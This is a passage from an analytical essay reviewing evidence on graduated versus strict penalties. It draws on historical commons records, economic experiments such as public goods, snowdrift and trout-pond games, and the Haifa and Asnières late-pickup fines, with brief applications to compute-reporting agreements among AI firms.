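The paper does not state whether the last two rows are shares of all rules or only of those with penalties. It also doesn't explain why its average lifespan for the English commons, 153.6 years, is below the 180-year minimum. De Moor and colleagues warn that the dates may reflect which documents survived more than when the commons actually existed.

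Some Dutch commons raised their fines for repeat offences. In 1621 the commoners of Exel decided to count everybody's sheep once a year. Anyone over their quota would pay 6 stuivers, a small coin, for each sheep at the first offence and double at the second, and the assembly would set the fine for a third. In Raalterwoold in 1806, collecting manure illegally cost 2 gulden the first time, 6 the second, and 12 each time after that. The same list charged 2 gulden for a stray herd of up to 25 sheep or pigs, 3 for a herd of up to 60, and a little over 5 for anything larger. Such fines rise with the gravity of the offence, but not in proportion to it, so the owner of 25 sheep paid 0.08 gulden for each animal and the owner of 60 paid 0.05.

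Such ladders were rare, however, and more than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no penalty. De Moor and colleagues concluded that graduated penalties were much less important than Ostrom had suggested. They related the overall use of penalties to how far users governed themselves. Dutch users met in assemblies that made the rules, monitored compliance and punished offenders, while Spanish users took part through the village council. In England the manor court held this power, and commoners could serve on its jury but had less control. The researchers suggested that people who helped write a rule may have understood the reasons for it and felt more responsible for the resource. Consistent with this, as the commons aged, the share of rules with penalties fell in the Netherlands and rose in England, until almost every new English rule had one.

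With only three countries and a few regions in each, it is hard to separate the effect of self-government from everything else that differed. The documents might account for part of the gap. Many of the Dutch rules come from books that also contained minutes of meetings, and the researchers coded permissions, which need no penalty, and management decisions alongside prohibitions. An English manor court recorded its rules while judging offences, so it may have written down more of the rules it meant to enforce with penalties.

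The proposal that commoners reserved graduated penalties mainly for immediate threats to their resources has less support. Coevorden, the Dutch common that used them most, had 99 graduated penalties, 25 of which concerned branding horses, burying dead animals, or maintaining fences and ditches. Neglecting any of these could quickly endanger crops or livestock. But these are only a quarter of the graduated penalties in one common, and the paper does not classify the other 74. De Moor and colleagues found a stronger pattern for penalties in general. Dutch rules about resources below the soil, which are non-renewable, had about 2.4 times the odds of carrying a penalty compared with other Dutch rules. The English rules showed no such difference, and the Spanish rules concerned only renewable resources.

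The study also defines graduated penalties more narrowly than Ostrom did. Its coders put fines that varied with circumstances or status in the separate "differentiated" category. Ostrom's principle includes "context", so many of the differentiated penalties in Spain could support it. Under her definition, the Spanish commons look much more like Castellón and less like a counterexample.

### Rules on paper and rules in use

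The penalties in a group's written rules can differ from those it imposes. In Castellón, the authorised fines were high but the actual fines were tiny, so the ordinances alone would suggest a much stricter system than the one that operated. Cox and colleagues describe a study of three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all of which had graduated penalties on paper. Only one applied them strictly, and it was the only one that managed its forest successfully. The two failures are not evidence against graduated penalties, since offenders there may never have faced escalating penalties in practice. They also don't show whether a flat fine, applied as strictly, would have saved the forests.

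Informal penalties leave even less trace, so De Moor and colleagues studied only formal ones. A village might have started with a quiet word, moved on to gossip and then to exclusion from shared work, and written none of these penalties down. A schedule of fines would also omit the sake that Japanese detectives drank. The low shares in the Dutch, Spanish and English records show that commons could last for centuries with few written graduated penalties, which is evidence against the claim that written ones are essential. However, we cannot tell from these shares how many of the commons treated first offenders gently.

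In other places there may have been little punishment to record. Cox and colleagues report Frances Cleaver's research on water management in the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, where people preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus instead of imposing penalties. The village that seemed to manage its water best was also notable for its farming, other joint activities and frequent parties. Cleaver saw cooperation over water as part of a wider web of family, church and labour-sharing ties, for which a schedule of fines would have been a poor substitute.

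Ties like these may also explain why graduated penalties and success go together in the coded cases. Cox and colleagues cite Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, who argued that the successful groups in Ostrom's book were all communities of "mutually vulnerable" people, and that this allowed them to satisfy the design principles. Neighbours who depend on one another can be lenient with a first offender because they have many other ways to punish a persistent one. If that is right, a group without such ties could adopt the same fines without getting the same compliance. Cox and colleagues could not test this directly. Too many entries were blank to analyse the principles together, so they tested each one separately, and groups that graduated their penalties may also have had accountable monitors, which were strongly associated with success.

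A commons' success or failure can also shape its penalties. In a statistical study of 95 community forests in India, which Cox and colleagues also discuss, forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre, who ran the study, concluded that villagers hired guards and fined people more often because their forest was already in trouble. That would make penalties look less useful than they are. Graduated penalties could just as easily look more useful than they are, since a group whose members mostly comply can easily forgive a lapse, while one that is losing its forest may feel it has to punish hard at once. Testing whether the penalty schedule itself makes a difference requires comparable groups that did not choose their own penalties. Experimenters can arrange this in laboratory games like those Ostrom ran with James Walker and Roy Gardner.

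## What do experiments comparing mild, strict and graduated penalties show?

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups of eight people divide tokens between two markets in every round. One market paid a fixed return per token. The other worked like a fishery. Its total return followed a quadratic curve, rising with the first tokens and falling as the group put in more, and members shared it in proportion to the tokens they had put in. The group earned most with 36 tokens in the shared market. Purely self-interested members would put in 8 each, or 64 in all, since the other seven bear most of the damage from an extra token. At 64 tokens, the group's extra earnings over the fixed-return market are only about 40 percent of what they would be at 36. Groups that could neither talk nor punish put in more than 64 and earned even less.

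### Fines without an agreement

After ten such rounds, the researchers let some groups talk face to face before members returned to their terminals to decide in private. Promises were not binding, and members saw only the group's total. If it was too high, they could scold the group but didn't know who had cheated. Some members broke their promises, but repeated talk still raised earnings a great deal.

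Other groups could not talk, but each member could pay a fee to fine another. Members fined one another often, although standard theory predicts that nobody will pay to do so. They used the shared market less heavily, and earnings before penalties went up. But the fees and fines exceeded those gains, leaving the groups substantially worse off. Most of the fines went to heavy users, but a few went to members who had held back, apparently as revenge by people who had been fined.

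The researchers also let groups talk once and then fine each other repeatedly. Some groups could use their discussion to decide whether to have penalties at all. Those that adopted their own system earned 90 percent of the optimum after fines, the highest figure in any of these common-pool experiments, and had few violations to punish. They may have done well partly because they were already more cooperative, since cooperative groups probably find it easier to agree on penalties.

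Fines did badly on their own even though the design favoured cooperation. Fehr and Gächter pointed out in *Cooperation and Punishment* that the same people stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could build individual reputations, which gave them a material reason to cooperate. But the silent groups had no agreed limit, so a member fined after putting in 10 tokens couldn't tell whether the others wanted 8, wanted 4, or were retaliating.

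Ostrom found much the same in 2010 with Janssen, Holahan and Lee. A press account, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), describes their computerised "microworld", in which participants move avatars around a screen that holds resource tokens. According to Noussair, van Soest and Stoop (2011), in *Punishment, reward, and cooperation in a framed field experiment*, penalties in this experiment did not reduce harvesting unless players could also communicate. Janssen and his colleagues suspected that, without an explanation, players could not tell whether a fine was for how much they had taken, where, or how fast.

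Noussair and colleagues then tried penalties on 112 customers of a trout pond. In the first 90 minutes, each fisherman could catch up to two fish per half hour. Each fish he caught shortened a second stage by ten minutes for each of the other three members of his group. The second stage lasted up to 150 minutes, with no catch limit, and fishermen earned €2 a fish. If everybody caught the maximum in the first stage, there would be no second stage. Nineteen of the 21 regular customers the researchers surveyed preferred waiting for the long second stage to fishing for six trout right away, so it was fairly clear that holding back served the group's interest. After each half hour, fishermen in some groups could give up five minutes of their own time to take 15 from somebody else.

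Being able to punish had no detectable effect on how many fish a group caught or how often its members cast their rods. Fishermen gave 27 of the 33 penalties to somebody who had caught a fish in that half hour. But the men who were penalized went on to catch more, about a third of a fish per penalty after adjusting for the tendency of unusual catches to return to the average. In other groups, fishermen could add to each other's time, which they did almost three times as often as fishermen gave penalties, but this worked no better.

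The experiment had only eight groups in each of these conditions, so it could have missed a modest effect. Luck also made penalties hard to interpret. Fishermen in the punishment groups caught nothing in almost three-quarters of their half-hour periods, so a man's catch was a poor guide to whether he was holding back. Noussair and colleagues add that anglers admire skill and may not have accepted a norm of catching fewer fish. A man penalised for a good catch might think the penalty improper and try harder to catch fish. The researchers expect similar problems wherever winners gain status or large rewards, as in price competition or a patent race.

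In these experiments, penalties alone apparently didn't reassure members the way Ostrom expected a mild first penalty to. Members first needed to agree on what counted as a violation.

### Graduated against strict, and rising against falling

None of these groups had a graduated schedule. Van Klingeren and Buskens compared graduated and strict penalties directly in a laboratory game with a common-pool resource. Members punished one another, and the graduated penalty rose with the offender's record. Either the researchers imposed the type of penalty or the members chose it. In their abstract, the researchers report that the results support graduated over strict penalties in the long term, and partially support chosen over imposed ones. Tyran and Feld had also found earlier that people contributed more under a fine too small to deter them if they had voted for it.

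Under Ostrom's explanation, an advantage should appear in the long term, because members need time to build up records and learn that one lapse will not ruin them. A long-term advantage would also fit a simpler explanation, that strict fines cause resentment and members have many rounds in which to retaliate or give up. The gentler start may also have mattered more than the increases, and testing this would require another group with a mild fine that never rose. The outcome measured was cooperation, which can improve while earnings fall, as happened in the silent groups in the 1992 game.

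Only this one experiment directly compares graduated and strict penalties, and a related experiment had a contrary result. *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* (Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues, 2017) compared fines that rise for a repeat offence with fines that fall, and found that falling fines reduced risky behaviour more. The theory behind that experiment resembles an earlier argument for a heavy first fine by Emons, one of the researchers.

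Suppose a member can violate in each of two rounds, gains 10 from each violation, and has a 50% chance of being caught each time. If the fine is 4 for the first detected violation and 36 for the second, the member does best by violating until it is caught, which earns 12 on average. If the fines are reversed, the member does better to comply, because violating in the first round would lose 4 on average, even if it violated again after being caught to take advantage of the lower second fine.

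A rising schedule of fines has hardly any time to work in a two-round game. A calculating member facing the rising fines of 4, 20 and 60 would violate in three-quarters of the rounds on average, compared with only about a tenth in a 20-round game. A longer game therefore removes much of the disadvantage of starting low. It doesn't explain why graduated penalties would do better than strict ones, since a large enough strict fine would deter the member from the start. The explanation must lie in how people in a group respond to severe fines. Perhaps members hesitate to impose a severe fine on somebody who may have made a mistake, which would make the strict penalty weaker in practice than on paper.

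Anderson and colleagues also found that past convictions deterred their subjects, and they count this as a behavioural finding. Being caught may therefore have had some effect besides changing the penalty for the next offence. A token first penalty would need such an effect to work.

### When is a mild fine large enough?

*If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) reports that which penalties work best depends on how heavy the burden of cooperating is. The paper uses the snowdrift game, in which two drivers on either side of a snowdrift can each shovel or stay in the car. If both shovel, each scores 1. If only one does, that driver scores 1 − r and the other 1 + r, and if neither does, both score 0. A larger r means a heavier burden for the driver who shovels alone. A driver who expects the other to stay in the car is still better off shovelling, whereas in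 the public goods game a player is never better off contributing.

Undergraduates played in groups of five. After each round, any cooperator could pay 1 to have every defector in the group fined. The fine was 2 in one treatment and 4 in the other. These are the 95 percent confidence intervals for the condition in which cooperating was cheap:

| r = 0.2 | Fine of 2 | Fine of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share cooperating | 71–85% | 65–89% |
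| Average score | 3.41–3.56 | 3.09–3.40 |

The larger fine produced no more cooperation and left players poorer. But when cooperating was expensive (r = 0.8), the larger fine raised both cooperation and scores. The smaller fine produced some extra cooperation but lowered the average score from between 1.72 and 2.15 without punishment to between 1.31 and 1.71. With the small fine, 50.4% of defectors defected again, compared with 22.4% with the large one.

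Jiang and colleagues suggest that small fines may work partly for psychological reasons, but the payoffs alone could explain most of the pattern. A player's score appears to be the sum of its results against the four others, so a player who defects while everyone else cooperates gains 4 × r, which is 0.8 when r is 0.2 and 3.2 when r is 0.8. A fine of 2 is larger than the first gain but smaller than the second, while a fine of 4 is larger than both. The "mild" fine of 2 was therefore already large enough to deter defection in the condition where it worked well. The first step of a graduated schedule is usually smaller than the gain from defecting, so it is more like the fine of 2 when r was 0.8, which left players worse off.

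The snowdrift game also makes a single violation harmless to the group. If four of the five members cooperate, the total score is the same as if all five do, because one driver can clear the road alone. Four cooperators and one defector was the most common group when cooperators gave up little and players could punish. Fining that defector only destroyed points, and larger fines destroyed more. In the public goods game, every withheld contribution lowers the group's total score. Compute reporting would resemble the snowdrift game if reports from most firms were nearly as useful as reports from all of them. That is unlikely when the missing report concerns the largest training run.

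A fine can also fail when it is slightly larger than the gain. Kamijo, Nihonsugi and colleagues (2011), in *Sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas*, put 184 students in groups of four that stayed together for 15 rounds. Each student had 24 points a round, and every point contributed paid 0.35 to each member, so it cost the giver 0.65. The experimenters set a required contribution of 12, 18 or 24 points. In some groups, an automatic rule took 12 points from everybody who fell short, and in others only from the lowest contributor, or from several if they tied. The averages per student were:

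| Required contribution | Contribution, all violators fined | Contribution, only the lowest fined | Earnings, all violators fined | Earnings, only the lowest fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| 18 | 15.9 | 12.4 | 28.0 | 26.6 |
| 24 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 26.9 |

A student who gives nothing instead of 18 points saves 11.7 points, so a certain fine of 12 makes complying slightly better. Yet when the requirement was 18 and every violator was fined, contributions declined over the 15 rounds and only four of the eight groups complied. Kamijo and colleagues suspect that members envied the violators. If three students give 18 and one gives nothing, the free rider ends the round with 30.9 points after the fine, about 6 more than each contributor. When the requirement is 12, the free rider and the contributors end with the same number of points, and contributions in those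 groups held steady.

Students' responses to free riders support this reading. When the requirement was 18, they gave an average of 18.08 points if nobody else in the group had given zero in the previous round, and 9.07 if somebody had. When it was 12, the averages were 12.56 and 11.23.

Token first penalties therefore look risky, at least where members can see what the others earn. A fine smaller than the gain from a violation leaves the violator ahead of everybody who complied, and conditional cooperators may stop contributing before the penalty rises enough to have an effect. In the Spanish irrigation districts, a farmer caught stealing water also lost face, which may have kept his neighbours from envying him, but the students had no such standing to lose. Kamijo and colleagues conjecture that showing members only the group's total might help, since it would hide the free riders. It would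 also hide whether the others were complying, and cooperation in Ostrom's account depends on members knowing this.

### Fining only the worst violator

When the requirement was 24, a student saved 15.6 points by giving nothing, more than the fine of 12. When every violator was fined, the fine was the same for giving 0 as for giving 20, so anyone who planned to fall short had no reason to give anything. Students paid 330 fines in 420 decisions and earned an average of 17.2 points, less than the 24 each would have kept with no contributions and no fines.

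Fining only the lowest contributor raised the average contribution from 6.6 to 14.6 and reduced the number of fines to 102. Every extra point a student gave now lowered the chance of being the lowest. In the equilibrium that Kamijo and colleagues calculated, a student who contributes k points pays the fine with probability

1 − 0.65k / 12

This probability is 1 for a student who gives nothing and a little under one-half for one who gives 10. Each extra point costs 0.65 and saves 0.65 in expected fines, so students should spread their contributions between 0 and 18, with an average of about 13.4. The actual average was slightly higher. Although the fine was flat, the average penalty rose with the seriousness of the violation, as it would if fines were graduated by seriousness.

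Fining only the lowest contributor has a weakness when the fine is large enough to deter. Once one member falls short, the others can cut their contributions to just above that member's without being fined. With a requirement of 18, only two of the eight groups had every member meet it throughout, and the other six never recovered after the first violations. Contributions were lower than when every violator was fined, though the difference was not statistically significant. An enforcer that can pursue only the worst cases would therefore lose least where the fine was already too weak to deter. In a questionnaire after the game, students with a requirement of 24 rated this rule fairer than fining every violator on four of seven questions, while at the lower requirements the ratings did not differ.

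### Records, rounds and stakes

The experiments measured different things over different lengths of time:

| Experiment | What differed | Who punished | Length | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrom and colleagues | Talk, fines, or both | Other members | Ten rounds, then further rounds under new rules | Group earnings |
| van Klingeren and Buskens | Graduated or strict penalties, imposed or chosen | Other members | Repeated rounds | Cooperation |
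| Anderson and colleagues | Rising or falling fines | A set schedule | Two stages | Risky behaviour |
| Jiang and colleagues | Fine of 2, fine of 4, or none | Other members | Repeated rounds | Cooperation and scores |
| Kamijo and colleagues | All violators fined, or only the lowest | An automatic rule | 15 rounds | Contributions and earnings |
| Noussair and colleagues | Penalties, rewards, or neither | Other members | Three half-hour periods | Fish caught and casts |

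The experiments disagree partly because members could keep track of each other in some and not in others. Kamijo and colleagues gave students new identification numbers every round, and the fishermen saw their group's catches in a new random order each time. Nobody in those groups could recognise a repeat offender, so the results apply to penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence, not to those that rise with repetition. Graduated penalties did well in van Klingeren and Buskens's experiment, where the penalty depended on the offender's history.

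The results also depended on who decided to punish. An automatic fine can't be an act of revenge, and nobody has to pay to impose it. Under peer punishment, the groups that did worst were those whose members chose whom to punish and could not explain why. The 1992 game and the trout pond are therefore a poor guide to an agreement with written rules and an official who applies them, but a better guide to one in which rivals retaliate for offences they have not defined.

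The stakes were low throughout. Kamijo's students earned an average of $19.86 for about 75 minutes, and none earned less than $12.00. The fishermen played for trout and for time at a pond where half a day costs €12.50 or €15. A farmer in Castellón could save a season's crop by stealing water, which is a much stronger temptation than any of these participants faced. Violations also did little lasting harm, because the experimenters renewed the students' points every round and restocked the pond after each half hour, so a group could forgive a first violation without losing much.

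## When does a penalty reduce trust and voluntary compliance?

A fine too small to deter could still do harm by weakening members' own reasons to comply, an effect known as crowding out. The deterrence condition does not account for this because it assumes that a fine adds a cost to a violation and changes nothing else. Members may read the fine as a price, stop treating the rule as an ethical matter, or come to believe that others comply only because they have to. These mechanisms can occur together, but a graduated schedule addresses some better than others.

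### A fine that parents read as a price

The best-known evidence comes from private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents had to collect their children by four in the afternoon and a teacher had to stay behind if they didn't. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten centres for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six centres chosen at random posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. At the start of the seventeenth week they cancelled it without explanation. The other four centres never had a fine. Their published counts give these averages per centre per week:

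| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Last month of the fine (weeks 13–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the centres that introduced a fine, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents knew that the teachers would notice every late arrival, so poor detection can't explain this. The fine was tiny compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. It was about what a babysitter earned in 30 to 40 minutes, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so a parent who treated it as a price was paying roughly the going rate for the extra childcare.

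Gneezy and Rustichini gave two main explanations and said they could not decide between them from their data. In one, parents had seen the waiting teacher as doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. Once her time had a price, they could buy as much of it as they liked without guilt. This explains the rise in late pickups, but the researchers had to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was cancelled, when the teacher's waiting should have become a favour again.

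The other explanation is that the fine gave parents information without changing their morals. The contract gave a closing time but did not specify what would happen to parents who missed it, so a parent who was late too often might have feared something serious. In the researchers' model, some owners can expel a child and others can only charge a fine, and parents don't know which kind they are dealing with. They limit their lateness to avoid the risk of expulsion. When an owner charges a fine, parents learn that she can't expel a child, and those who value the extra time at more than the fine come as late as they like. Cancelling the fine doesn't make them uncertain again, so they keep coming late.

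Which explanation is right matters a great deal for a graduated schedule. If the fine removed parents' guilt, a heavier fine for the next offence would only be a higher price. But if parents had concluded that a fine was the worst that could happen, announcing a heavier penalty for the next offence would have corrected that mistake.

Gneezy and Rustichini did not claim that every fine would increase lateness, and thought a large enough one would reduce it. They also studied only ten day-care centres, all in one part of Haifa. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues recreated the situation in a survey of people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents read a description of the day-care centre and reported how late they expected to be. In the initial results, fines reduced expected lateness, and respondents did not change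 their moral view of lateness as the price explanation predicts. This is weaker evidence than a count of actual arrivals, because people may sincerely expect a fine to keep them punctual and then decide on a busy afternoon that it is worth paying. A single survey answer also can't capture a gradual change like the one in Haifa, where parents took several weeks to settle at the higher level of lateness. But the failure to replicate is a good reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law about small fines.

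### From an ethical decision to a business one

A member who sees a fine as a price thinks they may break the agreement as long as they pay. The penalty may also act earlier, by changing how the member decides whether to comply. A manager who asks whether it is right to break an agreement may keep it even when breaking it would be profitable, but one who considers only profit will keep it only if the likely penalty exceeds the saving.

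In *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) had managers decide whether to keep an industry agreement on emissions under no penalty, a weak penalty or a strong one. In the first two of their three studies, weak penalties led to less cooperation than no penalties. The second study suggested that this happened because penalties led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

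If that explanation is right, compliance should fall when a group introduces a weak penalty and recover as the penalty grows. Both weak and strong penalties lead members to calculate whether to comply, but only a strong penalty makes complying the better choice.

Compute reporting is much more like an emissions agreement than a day-care centre, so this result counts especially against starting firms on token fines. But the result depends on managers having an ethical view of the agreement that a penalty can displace. Managers are less likely to have such a view in a company whose lawyers and accountants already assess every obligation by its cost. A penalty is then less likely to crowd out voluntary compliance, but only because there was little of it to begin with.

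In 2000 the economists Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis published experiments with villagers in rural Colombia, based on a local dilemma in which families gather firewood from a shared forest and all suffer if they take too much. Some groups faced a limit imposed from outside, with modest enforcement. Standard theory predicted that even modest enforcement would improve the group's results, but it didn't, because villagers who had been balancing their own interest against the group's began to choose more selfishly. Groups that were allowed to talk to one another did better than groups under the rule.

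The experiment is a clear example of crowding out because the weak enforcement should have helped even a group of purely selfish people. It doesn't show which feature of the enforcement was responsible, though. The rule came from outsiders, inspections were rare, and the fine was small relative to the gain from breaking the rule. Any of these could have caused the change, and Ostrom's warning is about outside rules combined with weak monitoring.

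### Compliance that looks forced

Members who comply to avoid a fine look the same as members who can be trusted. A fishing crew whose rivals all keep to their quota can conclude that its rivals are honest if nobody penalises cheating, but learns much less if there is a heavy penalty. A penalty takes away some of the evidence that conditional cooperators rely on, and people notice this loss only when enforcement ends or fails to reach some kinds of violation.

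In three experiments by Mulder and colleagues, some participants first faced a penalty for defecting, which was then removed. These participants trusted their fellow group members less than people who had never faced a penalty. The penalty also reduced cooperation when trust had been high at the start. Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer (2006), in *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, add that the effect depends on how much people trust the authority imposing the penalty.

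Penalties are hard to use as a temporary support while trust develops. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) found that having a penalty system made people more pessimistic about achieving the best result for the group. People who already had one strongly supported keeping it, whatever feedback they received. Introducing penalties could thus make a group depend on them when it would otherwise have managed without them.

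Lower trust also matters while the penalty is still in force, because no penalty covers every way to defect. In *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) gave people a way to defect that the penalty didn't cover. The penalty could then leave the group worse off, especially when members didn't expect the others to cooperate. For example, an AI company fined for failing to report a large training run might split the next one into several runs below the reporting threshold. A company that believes its rivals would report honestly without the fine has more reason to respect the purpose of the rule.

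Members may also trust each other less because someone thought a penalty was necessary. In *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems*, van der Weele (2007) modelled a population of egoists and conditional cooperators. The government knows how many egoists there are, but members know only their own type. A penalty can therefore signal that egoists are common and make conditional cooperators less willing to contribute, so the government may choose a low penalty to encourage trust. Mild penalties were a problem in Tenbrunsel and Messick's studies, but the two accounts can be reconciled if a mild penalty reassures members about each other while also prompting some of them to calculate whether to comply. Which effect is larger would depend on how many members had been worried about egoists.

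When members impose the penalties themselves, a threat also reveals something about the person making it. In an experiment Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2003, investors handed money to a partner, who could return some of the proceeds. Some investors could threaten to fine a partner who returned less than they asked for. Partners returned the most to investors who could have made the threat but chose not to, and the least to those who made it. Threats that revealed greed destroyed most of the partners' generosity, but threats that seemed fair did not. A first penalty too small to profit anyone could have an advantage because it is hard to mistake for greed.

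#### What people hear when a penalty ends

Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions*, tested whether an authority can prevent cooperation from falling when it removes a penalty by explaining why. In their public goods games, 2,823 participants played a round with a penalty and then, in nearly all conditions, a round without one. In the experiment with central punishment, the researchers drew one member of each group at random and took 1.6 tokens for each token that member had held back, which was too little to deter a self-interested player. Before the second round, they told some participants that they were removing the penalty because they trusted most people to invest enough. They told others that they did not trust most people to do so, and gave the rest no reason.

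Contributions held up better among participants who had heard the message of trust. Those who heard nothing behaved much like those who had heard that the researchers distrusted them. The results were similar whether an outsider or another group member imposed the penalties. Across the main experiments, the message of trust raised contributions by an average of 25 percent compared with no explanation. Participants who received it also trusted one another more.

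A message that costs nothing can therefore limit the damage, at least in the short term and when it comes from researchers whom participants have no reason to doubt. A company's rivals would find it harder to say the same thing convincingly. The experiments also leave Mulder's main claim untested, because everybody began with a penalty and there was no comparison group that had never faced one. Contributions may have fallen because the penalty had weakened trust, or because people expected others to give less once it was removed.

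### A mild fine that made a group richer

One experiment gives a much more favourable picture of weak penalties. In *The interaction of legal and social norm enforcement*, Kube and Traxler (2009) had 96 students play a public goods game in groups of four, with the same payoffs as the earlier four-member game, once under each of two sets of rules. Under the first, members could spend a token to take three from another member. The second kept this option and added a central fine of 1.2 tokens for each token a member contributed below the full 20, but each student had only a one-in-eight chance of being checked. Someone who contributed nothing therefore saved 12 tokens and faced an expected fine of 3.

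That fine alone is far below the deterrence condition, yet the students who began with it contributed 15.1 tokens on average, compared with 11.8 for those who began without it. They also punished one another less, partly because there was less to punish and partly because they seemed to leave some of the punishing to the central authority. The loss from giving and receiving peer punishment fell from 8.5 tokens per member to 3.6. Average earnings rose by a third, from 18.6 tokens to 24.7, though this excludes any cost of monitoring.

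The fine crowded out some of the members' punishment of one another, but not their willingness to contribute. Kube and Traxler estimate that each token withheld saved a student 0.60 and led to about 0.54 in extra punishment from the other three, so withholding was still slightly profitable. The fine added an expected penalty of 0.15, which was enough to make withholding unprofitable. Students punished less overall under the fine, but the extra punishment for each further token withheld stayed about the same. A weak penalty can therefore be useful if members already face other penalties that are almost large enough to make withholding unprofitable.

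When the researchers took the fine away from students who had begun with it, contributions fell from 15.1 to 13.1. That was still above the 11.8 among students who had never faced it, so there is no sign of the lasting harm that Mulder and colleagues describe. The comparison is imperfect because the first group was playing for a second time. Members punished even less than before instead of taking up punishment again. Average earnings hardly changed because the savings from milder punishment offset the loss from lower contributions.

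The students received no feedback between the two games, so they could not learn how little the fine mattered or how many others were ignoring it. According to Kube and Traxler, earlier work by Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found that a mild fine without peer punishment raised cooperation at first but could not sustain it in a repeated game. A mild fine may therefore fail to sustain cooperation in an agreement meant to last for years, unless the fine becomes heavier or other penalties support it.

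### Is the first step of a ladder a weak penalty?

These findings lead to the main objection to graduated schedules. The first step is normally a small fine, the kind that raised lateness in Haifa and reduced cooperation among managers. Every member with a clean record faces this fine for a first violation, including those who would have complied without any penalty. A schedule meant to be gentle with honest members would then lead them to weigh the fine against the benefit of breaking the rule, and the heavier fines would come only after the damage.

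A ladder of fines can reduce violations even if it turns some principled members into calculating ones. Take a group of 100 in which 90 members comply on principle and 10 violate in every round because they gain 10 each time. Without penalties, there are 200 violations over 20 rounds. Under the ladder of 4, 20 and 60 described earlier, with the second fine raised to 21 to break the tie, each calculating member violates about twice before the group catches them and then complies, so the total falls to about 20. Each principled member whom the first fine turns into a calculating one adds about two violations, so all 90 would have to change before the total returned to about 200.

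With a flat fine of 4, the 10 original violators would never stop, and each principled member who began to calculate would add 20 violations. The later steps therefore limit the harm that a weak first step can do, even if crowding out happens as the objection predicts. This protection takes time, however. In an agreement lasting only five rounds, the ladder would prevent about 31 of 50 violations, and 16 principled members starting to calculate would be enough to cancel the gain. The protection also disappears if the group abolishes the penalties, because those members would no longer have a reason to comply.

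Defenders of graduated penalties can go further and argue that the first penalty does not invite calculation at all. A price stays the same however often somebody pays it, but a first penalty announced as a warning that a heavier one will follow is available only once. The announcement also makes it clear that the group does not regard the violation as something to buy. In Gneezy and Rustichini's model, this is equivalent to the day-care owner posting a notice that she can and will expel children. Parents who then pay a small fine have no reason to conclude that nothing worse can happen.

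This addresses the price mechanism much better than the other two. A published list of rising fines gives a manager more to calculate with than a single fine does, so the heavier steps could reinforce the business frame. They could also make compliance look more forced. Members may suspect that others behave well only to avoid the heaviest penalty, and in van der Weele's model a severe penalty held in reserve might signal that egoists are common. But a penalty that only persistent offenders reach suggests that the group expects only a few bad members and many occasional lapses. None of these experiments tested which of these two conclusions members draw.

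#### Late parents in Asnières-sur-Seine

The closest field test comes from Asnières-sur-Seine, a town in the Paris region that introduced charges for late pick-ups at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the first year and compared it with Haifa. The town recorded but excused a family's first delay of the school year if it lasted no more than 15 minutes. If the family was late again, it paid for both delays. At €5 per quarter of an hour, a family that came ten minutes late each time would pay nothing at first, then €10, then €5 for each later delay. The first delay thus brought a suspended fine, which gave every family a reason to avoid a second delay.

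| | Haifa | Asnières-sur-Seine |
|---|---|---|
| First short delay | 10 shekels if over ten minutes | Excused, then charged if there was a second |
| Later delays | 10 shekels each | €1–10 per quarter-hour, depending on income |
| Heavier step announced | None | Exclusion of the child |
| Who designed the rule | Researchers | Parents, staff, councillors and town officials |
| Comparison group | Four centres without a fine | None |
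| Late pick-ups | Rose from 8.0 to 19.5 per centre per week | Fell from about 159 to 96 a month for the whole town |

Before 2013 the town sent a reminder letter to every late family. The change was therefore roughly from a warning with no penalty to a warning backed by a charge, and lateness fell by about 40 percent. Families in Asnières were also late for only about 0.6 percent of pick-ups before the charges, compared with roughly 5 percent in Haifa. The charges apparently didn't crowd out this high level of voluntary punctuality.

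The evidence for these figures is weaker than it looks. Only 11 of the 32 centres had usable records for 2012, and Deschamps and Pénin extrapolated the town's total from them. In those 11 centres, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013, but three centres had more than the year before. There was no control group, so other changes in the town could account for part of the fall. But staff probably recorded lateness less carefully before the charges, in which case the true fall was larger.

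The average delay also rose gradually from January 2013, and by May it exceeded the 2012 average. This could mean that parents were learning to treat the charge as paying for extra time, as they seem to have done in Haifa. It could equally mean that the charges had deterred avoidable short delays, so that the remaining delays were emergencies.

The scheme's success can't be credited to its mild first step either. Deschamps and Pénin give three reasons for the success: a working group that included parents spent a year preparing the rules; the town justified the charges by the burden on staff, not by the cost; and the charges rose with income and the length of the delay, with exclusion as a last resort. They acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. The charges also weren't weak for better-off families, who could be charged €40 for an hour's delay.

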